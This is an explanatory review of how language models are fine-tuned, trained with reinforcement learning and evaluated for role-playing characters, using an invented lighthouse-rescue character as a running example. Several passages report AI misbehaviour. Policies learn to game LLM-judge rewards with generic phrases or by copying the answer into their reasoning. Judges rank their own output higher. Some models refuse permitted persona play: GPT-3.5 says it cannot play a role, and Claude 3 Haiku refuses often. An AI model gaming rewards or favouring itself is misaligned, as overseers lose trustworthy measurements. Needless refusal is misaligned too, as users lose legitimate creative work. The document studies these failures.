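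For ChatHaruhi, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned ChatGLM2-6B, a small Chinese-English model. One version used 22,752 original dialogues, and another added about 32,000 simulated ones. The researchers planned a third that would learn the characters' original replies instead of their chatbot's. They compared the results only through sample replies. In one sample, the tuned model has the disobedient commander Li Yunlong apologise and promise always to obey. GPT-3.5, given the same retrieved scenes, had him argue back. In another, the tuned model reacts well as Haruhi, who has just heard about aliens and wants to know what they look like. These samples aren't enough to tell whether the tuning helped, but the first shows that a fine-tuned model can still be too polite.

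*CoSER* moved from short questions and answers to whole scenes. Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract 29,798 conversations from 771 well-known books, along with plot summaries and the characters' aims and experiences. All the speech comes from the books, but Claude inferred some of the actions and thoughts. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on every character in each conversation, including those with hardly any description. They varied the instructions, included thoughts in only some records, and mixed in general training data so that the models would keep their other skills.

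In the test, each model played all the characters in a scene, and GPT-4o deducted points for flaws from a starting score of 100. Training raised the average from 53.0 to 56.5 for the smaller model and from 55.5 to 59.1 for the larger one, just short of GPT-4o's own 60.0. Three human raters preferred the larger model, giving it 6.8 out of 10, compared with 6.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.0 for GPT-4o, although each rater scored only 20 scenes.

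Including the thoughts in training seems to help. Without them, the larger model's score fell from 59.1 to 56.0 and the smaller one's from 56.5 to 54.3. A plausible reason is that the same words can come from different motives. In one of the paper's examples, the larger CoSER model gave Cersei Lannister, from *A Game of Thrones*, the suppressed anger she has in the book, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made her stereotypically arrogant.

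Wang and colleagues also credit their use of real book dialogue, because a 70-billion-parameter model tuned on synthetic dialogue scored slightly below Llama 3.1 70B. But the tuned model was built on the earlier Llama 3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

Half of the test scenes came from books that the researchers had left out of fine-tuning, and the models improved on those too. But the books came from a list of readers' all-time favourites, so the original Llama models' pretraining data probably included a lot about them, which would not be true of an unknown series like "Far Harbour".

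*ACTOR* gives some idea of the improvement with a scene in which two characters discuss a model of a dome. In an untuned Qwen model's version, one character addresses himself by name, and then both give nearly the same description of a handshake. The smaller CoSER model's version avoids the repetition, and a character asks about the dome's shape before the talk turns to general reassurance. The comparison is only an illustration, because the two models have different origins and the researchers selected the scene.

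### Reinforcement learning for role-play

The masked loss compares the model's predictions with one fixed line, even when many other lines would do. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the ones with high scores more likely. Much of the newer role-play work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several replies to one prompt, and each gets a reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four replies from Wren earn 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the first two get +1 and the others get −1. Training then raises the probability of the first two and lowers that of the others.

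Choosing the reward is hard. *Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model name what matters for its reply before it answers, choosing from ten elements such as knowledge, worldview and emotion. The model is rewarded for choosing the right elements, describing them in words close to a reference, and giving a reply that shares words with a reference reply. A program can compute all three rewards without an LLM judge, but the last still favours familiar wording. If the reference reply is "We launch", the reply "Dawn is for the undertaker" earns almost nothing for wording, even if it suits the character.

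Tang and colleagues trained on only 650 examples, all from a benchmark called CharacterBench. They then tested on CharacterBench and on SocialBench, which measures social understanding and was not used in training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, CharacterBench | Qwen2.5-7B, SocialBench | Llama 3.2 3B, CharacterBench | Llama 3.2 3B, SocialBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.726 | 0.727 | 3.681 | 0.633 |
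| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.589 | 0.742 | 3.713 | 0.631 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.832 | 0.769 | 3.800 | 0.645 |

Reinforcement learning scored best in every column, while ordinary fine-tuning raised scores in two columns and lowered them in two. Much of the gain on CharacterBench came from better memory of the earlier conversation, for which the Qwen model's score rose from 3.94 to 4.44. Its score for sounding human fell slightly, and the Llama model's score for being engaging fell from 3.32 to 2.97. The training therefore made the characters more reliable but didn't clearly make them livelier.

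In the same comparison, Tang and colleagues tested nine earlier open role-play models, most of them trained on tens of thousands of examples or more. Eight scored below the untuned Qwen2.5-7B, including CoSER's smaller model, which scored 3.667. This may be partly because developers now give general chat models some role-play training. The supervised data for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a general-purpose model, includes role-playing alongside mathematics and coding. An older specialised model may outperform its own base model but not a newer chat model.

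When an LLM judge supplies the reward, the model can learn to write whatever raises its score. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a well-scored reply may contain both a phrase that only this character would use and a generic phrase that judges tend to score highly. Ordinary GRPO strengthens both equally, so the generic phrases build up over many rounds. The paper's method, RAPO, measures how much the character profile changes the model's uncertainty about each token, and treats tokens with a large change as specific to the role. It strengthens these tokens more in good replies and penalises them less in bad ones. According to the paper, RAPO beat GRPO at several model sizes on three benchmarks, including CoSER's.

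Other researchers have changed what the reward covers. *CRPO* (2026) scores the content of a reply separately from its style, so that a correct but bland reply is not rewarded as good role-play. *DynSess* (2026) begins with supervised fine-tuning and then optimises whole conversations, because a reply that works on its own may repeat a joke from earlier replies.

### Choosing between a prompt and fine-tuning

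A prompt needs a profile and a few good scenes. Fine-tuning can work with little more if the aim is only to change the style. *TINY_SCHILLER* (2026), a collection of German drama for small models, first trains a model with half a billion parameters on 7,454 examples of dialogue, then on 127 examples for a single character. The second step took three minutes on a consumer graphics card. This shows that the procedure needs little compute, but with only three examples held back for testing, it gives little evidence of how good the character is. Teaching a life story takes more data, and for most characters a language model would have to invent much of that data, as in *Character-LLM*.

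Computing time is therefore seldom the main expense, because someone has to correct the speaker names, remove the actor's interviews, check the generated scenes for false memories and repeat the work whenever the character changes. The saving comes later, through shorter prompts, and grows with the number of replies. It may be smaller than it appears, though. CoSER's models train with a profile and a scene description in the prompt, and they did better still with retrieved conversations and experiences added. In *RoleLLM*, by contrast, adding retrieved lines slightly lowered the tuned LLaMA model's knowledge score, from 38.1 to 36.7, probably because the lines were noisy and the model was small.

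A prompt is also easier to correct. If Wren should trust Rook in one conversation and distrust her in the next, the developer can change a sentence in the profile. A model fine-tuned on every season has learned both attitudes, and the developer still has to specify in the prompt which one applies. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the scenes look harmless.

For Wren, fine-tuning is worth considering if the model has to be small, will write a great many replies, or keeps apologising whatever the prompt says. To find out whether the training helped, the developer should hold back some scenes and test both the tuned model and the original model with the best available prompt on them. Wang and colleagues held back the last tenth of each book in *CoSER*. For "Far Harbour", scenes from every season would work better, because in the last one Wren has learned about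 the falsified log and treats Rook differently.

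## Training on film and video clips

A transcript of the boathouse scene contains Wren's order, "We launch", but not how she gives it. A clip might show that the sea is already over the slipway, that she answers before Rook has finished, and that she never looks at the regulations. Scripts and subtitles usually leave out most of this.

### From clip to tokens

A video model receives a clip as a series of still frames. An image encoder, a separate neural network, turns each frame into vectors that the language model can process like tokens. These vectors typically come before the text, in the order the frames appear in the clip, so the model can use them when it predicts the reply.

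They take up a lot of room. If each frame becomes 256 tokens, 128 frames need 32,768, about twelve times what ChatHaruhi allows for scenes and history together. They also slow the model down. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Video2Roleplay*, measured 2 seconds for a reply from text alone, 7.6 seconds with 32 frames and 17.5 seconds with 64. They therefore choose frames by the length of the video, up to a maximum of 128:

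| Length of video | Typical material | Frames kept |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 seconds | A single moment | Every frame |
| 5 seconds to 10 minutes | Vlogs (video diaries) | One every 5 seconds |
| Over 10 minutes | Documentaries | Key frames from different scenes |

To find the key frames, a program takes one frame per second and keeps those whose pixels differ enough from the previous frame's. It divides these into groups, picks a representative from each, and merges neighbours that look alike.

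These rules work better for events than for facial expressions. With one frame every five seconds, a one-second glance has about a one-in-five chance of being sampled. In a long video, the program is more likely to keep a breaking wave than a change in Wren's expression, because the wave alters far more pixels.

### Dialogue written from captions

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of 60,000 videos and 700,000 dialogues that contains no fictional characters. The videos are everyday clips, vlogs and personal documentaries of real people, taken from Chinese social media sites. To produce the synthetic dialogues, a language model described 64 frames from each video, and a second step condensed the descriptions into a caption. Several language models then wrote questions and first-person answers from the caption, using real comments as examples of style.

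Such a caption leaves out much of the clip. Several of the published samples begin with a woman waking up and going about her daily routine. If a caption leaves out a tired look, the generated answer can match it only by chance, even though the model receives the frames during training. For Wren, a caption such as "two women talk in a boathouse" would produce dialogue that could belong to almost anyone.

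The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune InternVL2.5-8B, an open model that accepts images and video. LLM judges scored its answers to 328 questions from social media, and fine-tuning raised its average from 46.67 to 72.28 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 69.14 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.67. The tuned model had the highest score for sounding human, and in a small user study it won 57 per cent of the votes against 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the voters were choosing the reply closer to a real blogger's, which tests style more than the ability to play a particular person.

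A comparison within the study gives a better idea of what the video contributed. It adds an eighth measure, the relevance of the reply to the video, so the averages are lower:

| Training | Average of eight measures | Relevance to the video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.29 | 11.61 |
| Dialogues only | 60.74 | 14.20 |
| Dialogues and video | 66.18 | 23.43 |

About three quarters of the improvement came from the dialogues alone. Adding video helped on every measure, but a relevance score of 23 out of 100 means most replies were still barely related to what was on screen. Fine-tuning also slightly lowered most scores on general tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 76.27 to 75.36.

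### Cutting film clips without giving away the answer

*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* is closer to the case of Wren, because it uses fictional characters from 37 films, including the *Harry Potter* and *Lord of the Rings* series. The researchers used software to extract each spoken line with its times and speaker, then corrected the results by hand. They paired the lines so that one character acts as the user and another as the character to play. A reply had to start within 10 seconds of the line before it, and the next exchange within 20 seconds of the reply, which keeps each conversation on one event.

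Each training sample pairs a character's reply with the preceding dialogue, profiles of both speakers and a video clip. The clip must not reveal the reply. For example, if the model is playing Wren and has to predict the line "Then row, Rook," a clip that runs two seconds too long may show Wren handing over the oar, or even the line itself in a subtitle. The model could then learn to read the reply from the clip, which it can't do in a real conversation because Wren has not yet replied.

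The researchers therefore end each clip when the other character stops speaking. They also crop out the subtitles and remove the sound. They put all samples from a clip in the same set, either training or test, so that the model isn't tested on scenes it was trained on.

Of the 34,831 samples, only 4,459 use original film dialogue. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the other 30,372 (87 per cent) from the original lines, the profiles and a written description of the clip. It kept one of the original speakers as the character to play and added a new partner, imagined to be just off camera. The partner can come from another fictional world, so Harry Potter can discuss an event in Middle-earth.

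Some of the new partners are fans who ask the character about thoughts and feelings. This could teach a model playing Wren the wrong habit. If a fan on the slipway asks how she feels about her brother, a language model asked to write 10 to 16 turns of natural conversation will probably write an answer for her.

### Rewards for seeing, thinking and speaking

The method, called EBM-RL (for eye, brain and mouth), starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open video model. It has the model write three separate parts: a description of what is visible, reasoning about the situation, and the spoken line. Because the parts are separate, if Wren says the wrong thing, a developer can check whether the model misread the picture or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

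Training has two stages. First, Gemini 3 Pro received about 2,300 samples with the correct line included, and wrote a description and reasoning that would lead to it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these examples to teach it the format. They then used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares several replies to the same prompt, on the full training set. Each part of the reply has its own reward:

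| Part | Text for Wren (invented) | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Two women in a boathouse at night. One holds an open book. Waves cover the slipway. | A close match between the description and the frames |
| Thinking | The water is rising and Rook wants to wait. Wren puts the man's life before the regulations. | A higher probability for the real next line, given the description and reasoning |
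| Speaking | "We launch." | A meaning close to the reference line |

A fourth reward is for putting the parts in the right order and format.

For the visual reward, a model called CLIP turns the frames and the description into vectors, and the reward is the highest cosine similarity between the description and any one frame. The researchers also tried averaging over the best-matching fifth of the frames for each sentence, but this lowered the final score from 73.13 to 72.37. They suggest that dialogue often depends on one brief, striking moment, which an average would dilute.

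The reward for thinking, the "perceptual-cognitive gain", measures how much the first two parts help to predict what the character really says:

gain = (1/T) Σ log p(dₜ | x, z, d₁ … dₜ₋₁) − (1/T) Σ log p(dₜ | x, d₁ … dₜ₋₁) − C

Here d₁ to d_T are the tokens of the real next line, x is the clip with the profiles and dialogue, z is the model's description and reasoning, and C is a penalty for copying. A frozen reference model computes the probabilities, so the model being trained cannot raise its reward by changing how it scores the line.

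Each average is the loss from text fine-tuning with its sign reversed, so without copying, the gain is the drop in loss. If the reasoning about the rising water doubles the probability of "launch", the loss for "We launch." falls from 0.77 to 0.54, as before, and the gain is 0.23.

The model could cheat by writing "She will say, 'We launch'" in its reasoning. Before computing the gain, a program therefore removes reasoning sentences that share too much wording with the model's own spoken line. C is the proportion of sentences removed. If one sentence in four copies the line, C is 0.25, and a gain of 0.23 becomes a small loss.

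### How much the film training helped

GPT-5-mini scored the replies from 0 to 100 on three measures: how well they fit what is on screen, how believably the character reacts to the situation, and how natural the line sounds as speech.

| Model | Fit with the video | Character in the situation | Natural speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 70.75 | 65.05 | 71.71 | 69.17 |
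| The same, after supervised fine-tuning | 70.82 | 66.46 | 72.08 | 69.79 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 74.25 | 70.37 | 74.78 | 73.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, untuned | 74.61 | 71.01 | 73.32 | 72.98 |
| GPT-5 | 79.11 | 79.01 | 81.22 | 79.78 |

Supervised fine-tuning added 0.62 points, and reinforcement learning added another 3.34. In a second round of scoring with the same judge, the supervised gain shrank to 0.22, which is too small to mean much. But supervised fine-tuning used only about 2,300 examples, while reinforcement learning used more than 31,000 samples. No result was reported for supervised fine-tuning on the full set, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes better use of the same footage.

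Most of the improvement seems to depend on the gain reward. Without it, the average fell to 69.90, close to the supervised model's score, whereas without the visual reward it was still 72.44. The average also appears sensitive to the balance between the rewards. In one variant, a slightly heavier weight on matching the reference line lowered it to 70.26. Since all the main results come from a single training run, part of that drop could be chance.

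The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the clips, because it includes no model trained on the same dialogue without them. The nearest test gave three text-only role-play models a written description of each video. Their replies fitted the video better, but two of the three scored slightly lower for character. *Through the Lens of Character* (2026) calls this kind of competition between the picture and the role "modality-role interference". In one of its samples, a model playing the engineer Howard Wolowitz spends much of its reply describing the clocks in an image. With a different method of generating text, the reply mentions that he designs hardware for space.

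On 11 films excluded from training, the untuned 7B model scored 69.36 and the reinforcement-trained 7B model scored 72.73, so the improvement carried over to new characters. The 32B model scored 74.64 on the same films. The trained 7B model had matched it on films from the training set, which suggests that some of what the smaller model learned was specific to those films.

Five people who knew the films rated replies to 300 samples and found a larger difference between the models than GPT-5-mini's scores showed. For the character's reaction to the situation, they rated the reinforcement-trained model above the supervised one in 64 per cent of samples and below it in 15 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash, the second judge, also ranked the models in much the same order. The improvement is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

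The definition of good acting is more doubtful. Under the judge's instructions, a humorous character in mortal danger should not tell jokes, and the prompt for the supervised examples contained a similar rule. That may suit many film heroes, but Rook jokes when she is frightened, so her remark about the new boots could lose points for being in character. A developer should replace such general rules with the character's own habits before using this method.

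### Adding the voice

Because the film clips had no sound, the model could not learn from a character's tone of voice. Speech researchers build characters in two main ways. A cascaded system turns the user's speech into text, has a language model write the reply, and uses a speech synthesiser to voice it. An end-to-end model takes in speech and produces speech directly.

As with video, much of the training data is synthetic. *VITA-QinYu* (2026) used audiobooks to build more than 20,000 character profiles, then generated 80,000 scripts and the speech for them. *SpeechRole* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took 98 characters from films, television, animation and games. GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues, and speech synthesisers cloned each voice from a short recording, producing about 111,000 spoken dialogues. For each character, a program chose the recording most similar to the character's other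 clips. This favours a character's typical voice. Wren's is level, so the only scene in which she shouts would never be chosen.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, an end-to-end model, on this data. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each spoken reply against reference recordings, with a score of 1 meaning equally good. The model's English average rose from 0.568 to 0.801, and it scored 0.783 on 20 characters that were not in the training data. Its score for appropriate emotion rose from 0.452 to 0.660. A cascaded system built on Llama 3.1 8B scored higher, at 0.957 overall, but it had an advantage because its speech synthesiser was one of the three that produced the references.

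*ActorMind* (Chen, Xue and Guo, 2026) instead uses original performances, taking 7,653 lines from the first season of the sitcom *Friends*, a little over five hours of speech. The system is given the character's next line and determines only how it is delivered. One component describes the other speakers' tone in words. A language model uses this description, the scene and the character's profile to infer the character's emotion. The system then finds an earlier recording in which the character expresses a similar emotion, and a synthesiser imitates that recording while speaking the new line. With this method, the system could draw on the scene in which Wren shouts when she needs to shout again.

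The user's voice also affects how well a model plays a character. *OmniCharacter* (2025) found that removing the audio input from its model reduced both its consistency with the character and its conversational ability. *RoleBreak* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) played the same words to one speech model in different tones. The model's score for staying in character was 50.6 with a neutral voice and 56.0 with an angry one. It is unclear why the angry voice raised the score, but a test that uses only calm speakers may not predict how a character behaves with an upset user.

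Wang and colleagues also tested nine spoken role-play systems in conversations that averaged about 22 turns. An automatic classifier checked whether the voice expressed a suitable emotion in turns that called for one. No system scored above 14.7 out of 100, and guessing at random among eight emotions would score about 12.5. The researchers don't report checking the classifier against human listeners, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Still, increasing the language model in a cascaded system from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters raised the score for staying in character from 58.6 to 80.3, but the score for emotion only from 13.0 to 14.1. The larger model wrote better lines, but the same synthesiser read them out, so a better language model could make Wren give the right order in a storm and still leave her voice without urgency.

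## Measuring whether the model is in character

Hale, the new deckhand, reports a man clinging to a mast and says that Rook wants to wait for daylight. Two models playing Wren give these invented replies:

- Reply A: "Then we wait. Dawn, Hale. Stow the oars."
- Reply B: "I'm so sorry you're in this position. A man's life is at risk, so I think we should launch the boat right away."

Reply A has Wren's short sentences and uses a surname, but it leaves the man to drown. Reply B makes the decision Wren would make, but sounds like the default assistant. A judge that gives one overall score might give both a 3 out of 5, even though the model that wrote Reply A needs more examples of what Wren does under orders and the model that wrote Reply B needs more of her lines.

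Voice and decisions therefore need separate scores, and so do accuracy about the story's facts, the character's values and her stability over many turns. Values need their own score because people can make the same decision for different reasons. "We launch, Hale. There's salvage money in it" matches Wren's voice and the decision she would make, but she would never give that reason. Chen and colleagues also separate fidelity to one character from general skills such as fluency, which a model can show in any role.

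*Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that a system can keep up a persona's voice without ever predicting its decisions correctly. Results from *CoSER* suggest that the two abilities don't always go together. GPT-4o was better than Llama 3.1 70B at acting out scenes from novels, but it scored 76 per cent on LifeChoice and Llama scored 86. In LifeChoice, which *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) also uses, a model reads a character's biography, a situation and several options, and has to pick what the character chose in the story. Some models may have picked correctly because they remembered the plots.

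### The main instruments

*CharacterEval* (Tu, Fan and colleagues, 2024) tests single replies. The model receives a character's profile and a conversation from a Chinese novel or script, and writes the next reply. Twelve people rated such replies from 1 to 5 on measures including fluency, accurate knowledge, manner of speech and empathy. The researchers then trained a 13-billion-parameter model to predict those ratings, so a score is an estimate of what these raters would have given. The best of 15 models averaged 2.76 for consistency with the character, so a 3 was a good result at the time.

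The *CoSER* test, in which one model plays every character in a whole scene, keeps each character's motives and private thoughts hidden from the others. A second model chooses who speaks next, and a third describes what happens around them, for up to 20 turns. GPT-4o then compares the scene with the original and lists its flaws, rating each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). Wang and colleagues compute the score as follows:

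score = 100 − 5 × (sum of the severities) + 1.5 × (number of messages)

The last term compensates for longer scenes having more room for flaws. Suppose that in a 12-message scene, Wren calls Hale by his first name (severity 2), apologises to Rook (3) and talks freely about her brother (4). The severities add up to 9, so the score is 100 − 45 + 18 = 73.

The judge does this separately for four dimensions: how human the characters seem, how faithful they are to the book, how well the story flows and how closely it follows the original. The published average can hide large differences between the four scores. GPT-4o's average of 60 included 80 for the flow of the story and 49 for the characters' fidelity to the book.

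Scores from different papers are not comparable, because researchers use different judges and set-ups. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge, while *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) uses GPT-4o and runs 30 turns. *ACTOR* uses GPT-5.6-Luna and compares models only within its own experiment.

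*PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write an interview to suit each persona. The model picks fitting settings from a list of 150 and writes questions for five tasks: choosing an action, justifying an action, speaking in the right manner, staying true to the description and responding to provocation. It also writes a sample answer for each score from 1 to 5. Two judge models use these samples to grade the replies, and the final score is the average of their grades.

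A PersonaGym score measures how well separate answers fit a description, so it gives little evidence of whether a model stays in character over a conversation. It also separates models poorly. Eight of the ten models scored between 4.36 and 4.51, and the small Llama 3 8B tied with GPT-4.1 at 4.49. Samuel and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily better at playing personas, but the scores may also be close because the questions were too easy.

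According to earlier research cited in *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs* (2024), a model's answers to a personality questionnaire may conflict with how it behaves in the role. InCharacter, a 2024 benchmark, therefore interviews the character and compares the resulting personality profile with the one expected for that character. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o matched 77 per cent of individual Big Five traits but the full profile only 33 per cent of the time.

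*CharacterEval* also includes a questionnaire, and its results show that a model can score well on personality without staying in character. GPT-3.5 came last for consistency with the character, and it sometimes replied that it was an AI assistant and could not play a role. Yet its questionnaire answers matched the expected personality types with an accuracy of 0.653, slightly higher than the 0.648 for InternLM-20B, which came third for consistency.

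### Comparing two replies

A judge can also compare two replies directly, which avoids having to decide what a 3 or a 4 means. But LLM judges can favour a reply because of its position in the prompt. The developer should therefore run each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only if the same reply wins both times.

Suppose the judge has Wren's profile and the scene with the man on the mast, and compares these invented replies:

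- Short: "We launch. Hale, the winch."
- Long: "We launch at once, Hale! No regulation ever written is worth a man's life, and I will not stand here while the sea takes him."
- Polite: Reply B from above, with its apology.

| Pair | Winner with the short reply first | Winner with the short reply second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and long | Short | Long | Tie |
| Short and polite | Short | Short | Short wins |

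In the first pair, the judge chose whichever reply came first, so we can't learn anything about Wren from its choice. Judging the pair in only one order would have recorded a win for one of the models. Counting such pairs as ties doesn't remove all the noise, because a judge that chose at random would still produce a win in half of all pairs. Over 40 pairs, that would be about ten wins for each model and 20 ties, so a result of 12 wins to eight is very weak evidence that one model is better.

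Swapping the order of the replies does not correct a judge's bias toward longer ones. A judge with this bias would pick the speech about regulations in both runs, even though Wren doesn't make speeches. The judge's instructions should therefore specify that she is brief.

*CPO* (2025) applies the same method to whole conversations, with a judge comparing each pair of models on 50 simulated conversations of 15 turns each. The order of items in a scoring guide can also affect scores, so *PsyAgent* (2026) ran PersonaGym a second time with the items in reverse order.

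### How far to trust the judge

Agreement with human raters varies widely between measures. In *CharacterEval*, the trained scorer had an overall correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while GPT-4 reached at most 0.39. The trained scorer's correlation was 0.88 for the character's physical behaviour but only 0.34 for accurate knowledge, so checking story facts against a written list is safer than relying on such a score.

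Wang and colleagues compared judges by how often they agreed with people about which models were better:

| Method | Agreement with human raters |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o without the original dialogue | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 without the original dialogue | 77.2% |
| BLEU (overlap in wording with the original) | 75.3% |

BLEU, which counts shared phrases, surprisingly did better than GPT-4o. But the study compared only seven models, and the one people liked best had been trained on dialogue from novels, which also raised its overlap with the original lines. BLEU is also a poor way to grade a single reply, since a good line may share no words with the original.

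Models used as judges also tend to favour their own output. The human raters preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o, but GPT-4o ranked itself higher when it was the judge. In *CharacterEval*, GPT-4 gave itself 4.91 for consistency with the character, the highest score of all 15 models, while the trained scorer gave it 2.70 and placed it sixth. Using a judge from a different company than the tested models reduces this risk.

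When a character is famous, the judge can grade a reply against what it learned about the character in training. If "Far Harbour" were famous and a developer had deliberately changed the story to give Wren a living brother, the judge might count every mention of him as a mistake. Peng and Chen remove the character's name to limit this effect. With an unknown character, the judge has only what the developer supplies. DeepSeek-R1 hardly needed the original dialogue to judge characters from well-known books, but it might need the dialogue much more for an obscure series.

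Judges can also score fluent replies too highly. In an example from Samuel and colleagues, three models played a young London writer, and the judges scored their manner of speech 4.5, 4.5 and 4.0. Human raters gave them 2, 2 and 3, because the replies lacked the sophisticated language expected of a writer and only one used any British expressions. Across 100 personas, the judges' overall scores had an average rank correlation of 0.75 with human scores. That is fairly high, but the check covered only GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models, which are now very old.

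Some scoring guides reward mildness. On PersonaGym's provocation task, a less toxic reply earns a higher score whatever the persona. Claude 3 Haiku scored 4.94 on this task, although it refused to play personas far more often than any other model and came last overall. If a harbour official told Wren that her brother had deserved to drown, a savage answer might be in character, but it would probably score badly and a gentle one well.

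### Fixed transcripts and live conversation

Many benchmarks give every model the same conversation to continue, which makes the comparison look fair but removes each model's own mistakes from the context. If a model has Wren apologise out of character in its fourth reply, the fixed transcript replaces the apology with an in-character line before the model writes its fifth. In a real conversation, the apology stays in the context and makes another one more likely.

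Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, measured how much a character's earlier replies affect later ones. They rewrote the character's side of five real conversations in a better and a worse version, keeping the user's messages and all the events the same. Four models then continued both versions. On a five-point scale, their replies averaged 4.64 after the better version and 4.30 after the worse one. The difference was largest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 0.57, and smallest for GPT-5.1, at 0.10.

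The better history might have raised scores by influencing the judge rather than by improving the replies. To check, the researchers swapped the histories shown to the judge and left the replies unchanged. The weaker replies scored lower next to the better history (3.85 instead of 4.30), probably because the contrast was greater. The models had therefore written better replies after better history, so a test that uses a fixed transcript partly measures the quality of text the tested model didn't write.

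Starting scenes with original messages can make models look more alike. In *CoSER*, the gap between a large and a small Qwen model shrank from 11.5 points to 8.8 when scenes began with three original messages. *CoSER* describes this as a more controlled test because those messages set the style and direction. But the 11.5-point gap is more relevant to a developer choosing a model for real conversations.

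Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, PALATE, uses live conversations with simulated users. Five volunteers chatted with role-play characters, writing about 1,000 messages each, and rated the replies. The researchers used most of these messages to train a LoRA adapter for each volunteer, so that a model would write as that person does and end the conversation when that person would. When a judge had to pick the human message from a pair, it picked the simulated one 56 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the simulated message came from a model that had only been prompted to act as a user, the judge picked it just 18 per cent of the time.

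The simulated users each talked to 16 models playing ten characters, twice per character, for a total of 1,600 conversations. GPT-5.4 scored highest on single replies and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whole conversations. A stable character can still be dull. Grok 4.3 scored 4.38 out of 5 for keeping its persona stable but 1.71 for moving the plot forward.

Scores for long conversations depend more on the judge than scores for single replies do. When Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro regraded a sample, their rankings for single replies correlated with those of GPT-5.5, the main judge, at 0.89 and 0.84. For whole conversations, the correlations fell to 0.70 and 0.53.

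PALATE also predicts which replies a particular user will like. A general scoring guide ranked pairs of replies as the user did about half the time, no better than chance. A guide built from that user's own ratings did so 61 per cent of the time. But these scores measure satisfaction, and some users might enjoy a Wren who apologises, even if that is out of character. It is unclear how far the results apply to other people, because the test included only five users.

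Other live tests control the conversation more tightly. In *PersonaArena* (2026), the tested model plays the protagonist and the same Qwen model plays everyone else. Three judge models score the result, and a fourth settles large disagreements. In *DynSess*, the judge starts at 3 out of 5 and must find explicit evidence before raising or lowering the score, which should discourage high marks for replies that are merely fluent.

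### A test set for one character

A developer building Wren needs to know which part of the character fails, so a small set of targeted tests is more useful than a general benchmark. All the examples here are invented:

| Failure | Test | Wren passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong voice | Hale asks where the ropes are and what time to eat. | She is brief, uses his surname and doesn't apologise. |
| Wrong story fact | Pike asks what she did about the herring boat. | She says that she launched before dawn. |
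| Wrong decision | A new order forbids a rescue in fog, and a child is in the water. | She breaks the order. |
| Wrong values | Hale suggests that she launched for the salvage money. | She rejects this as her reason. |
| Confusion with Rook | The model plays the same storm as each woman, with the names removed. | A reader who knows the series can tell them apart. |
| Knowledge she should lack | In the first season, Hale asks whether Rook would falsify the log. | She defends Rook. |
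| Loss of the character | A live conversation runs to 40 turns, with the voice and decision tests at turns 5, 20 and 40. | She does as well at turn 40 as at turn 5. |
| Unintended behaviour | Harmful requests go to the model in the role and with the role removed. | It refuses as reliably as the original model did. |

The developer should run each test about 20 times with different wording, because the same model can answer well once and badly the next time. Even with 20 runs, the difference between 18 passes for one model and 16 for another could easily be due to chance. The developer should also report the results of each test separately, because matching the character's voice perfectly does not make up for a serious failure in behavior, such as not rescuing a child from the water.

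A simple program can check for first names and the word "sorry", and a person can easily see whether the boat launches. For the other tests, an LLM judge should have the profile and the relevant scenes, and grade each sentence separately, as in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025). A judge that grades the whole reply at once can miss one apology among several good lines. Somebody who knows the series should then grade about 50 of the same replies without seeing the judge's marks. If the two often disagree on a test, a person should do the grading for that test.

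## What the character's name contributes

One of the tests for Wren removes the names and checks whether a reader who knows "Far Harbour" can tell her from Rook. A model can find this hard too, because most lines would suit either woman. As an idealisation with invented numbers, suppose that the series is famous, that Wren and Rook are equally likely to be speaking, and that each of three lines is 1.3 times as likely to come from Wren. If the lines count as independent evidence, the ratios multiply:

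1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

The odds that Wren is speaking are then about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69 per cent. If the script also gives her name, and the name multiplies the odds by 100, they rise to about 220 to 1, or 99.5 per cent. About 18 lines like these would provide as much evidence as the name.

Real lines are not independent, so multiplying their ratios can overstate the evidence. Three short sentences, for example, may all come from the same habit. A few individual lines are much stronger evidence than 1.3 to 1. Any fan would recognize Wren from "Dawn is for the undertaker, Pike."

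A famous character's name identifies the speaker and also lets the model use facts that the prompt leaves out, such as a drowned brother or a herring boat. An unknown name can only link Wren's profile to her lines in the prompt.

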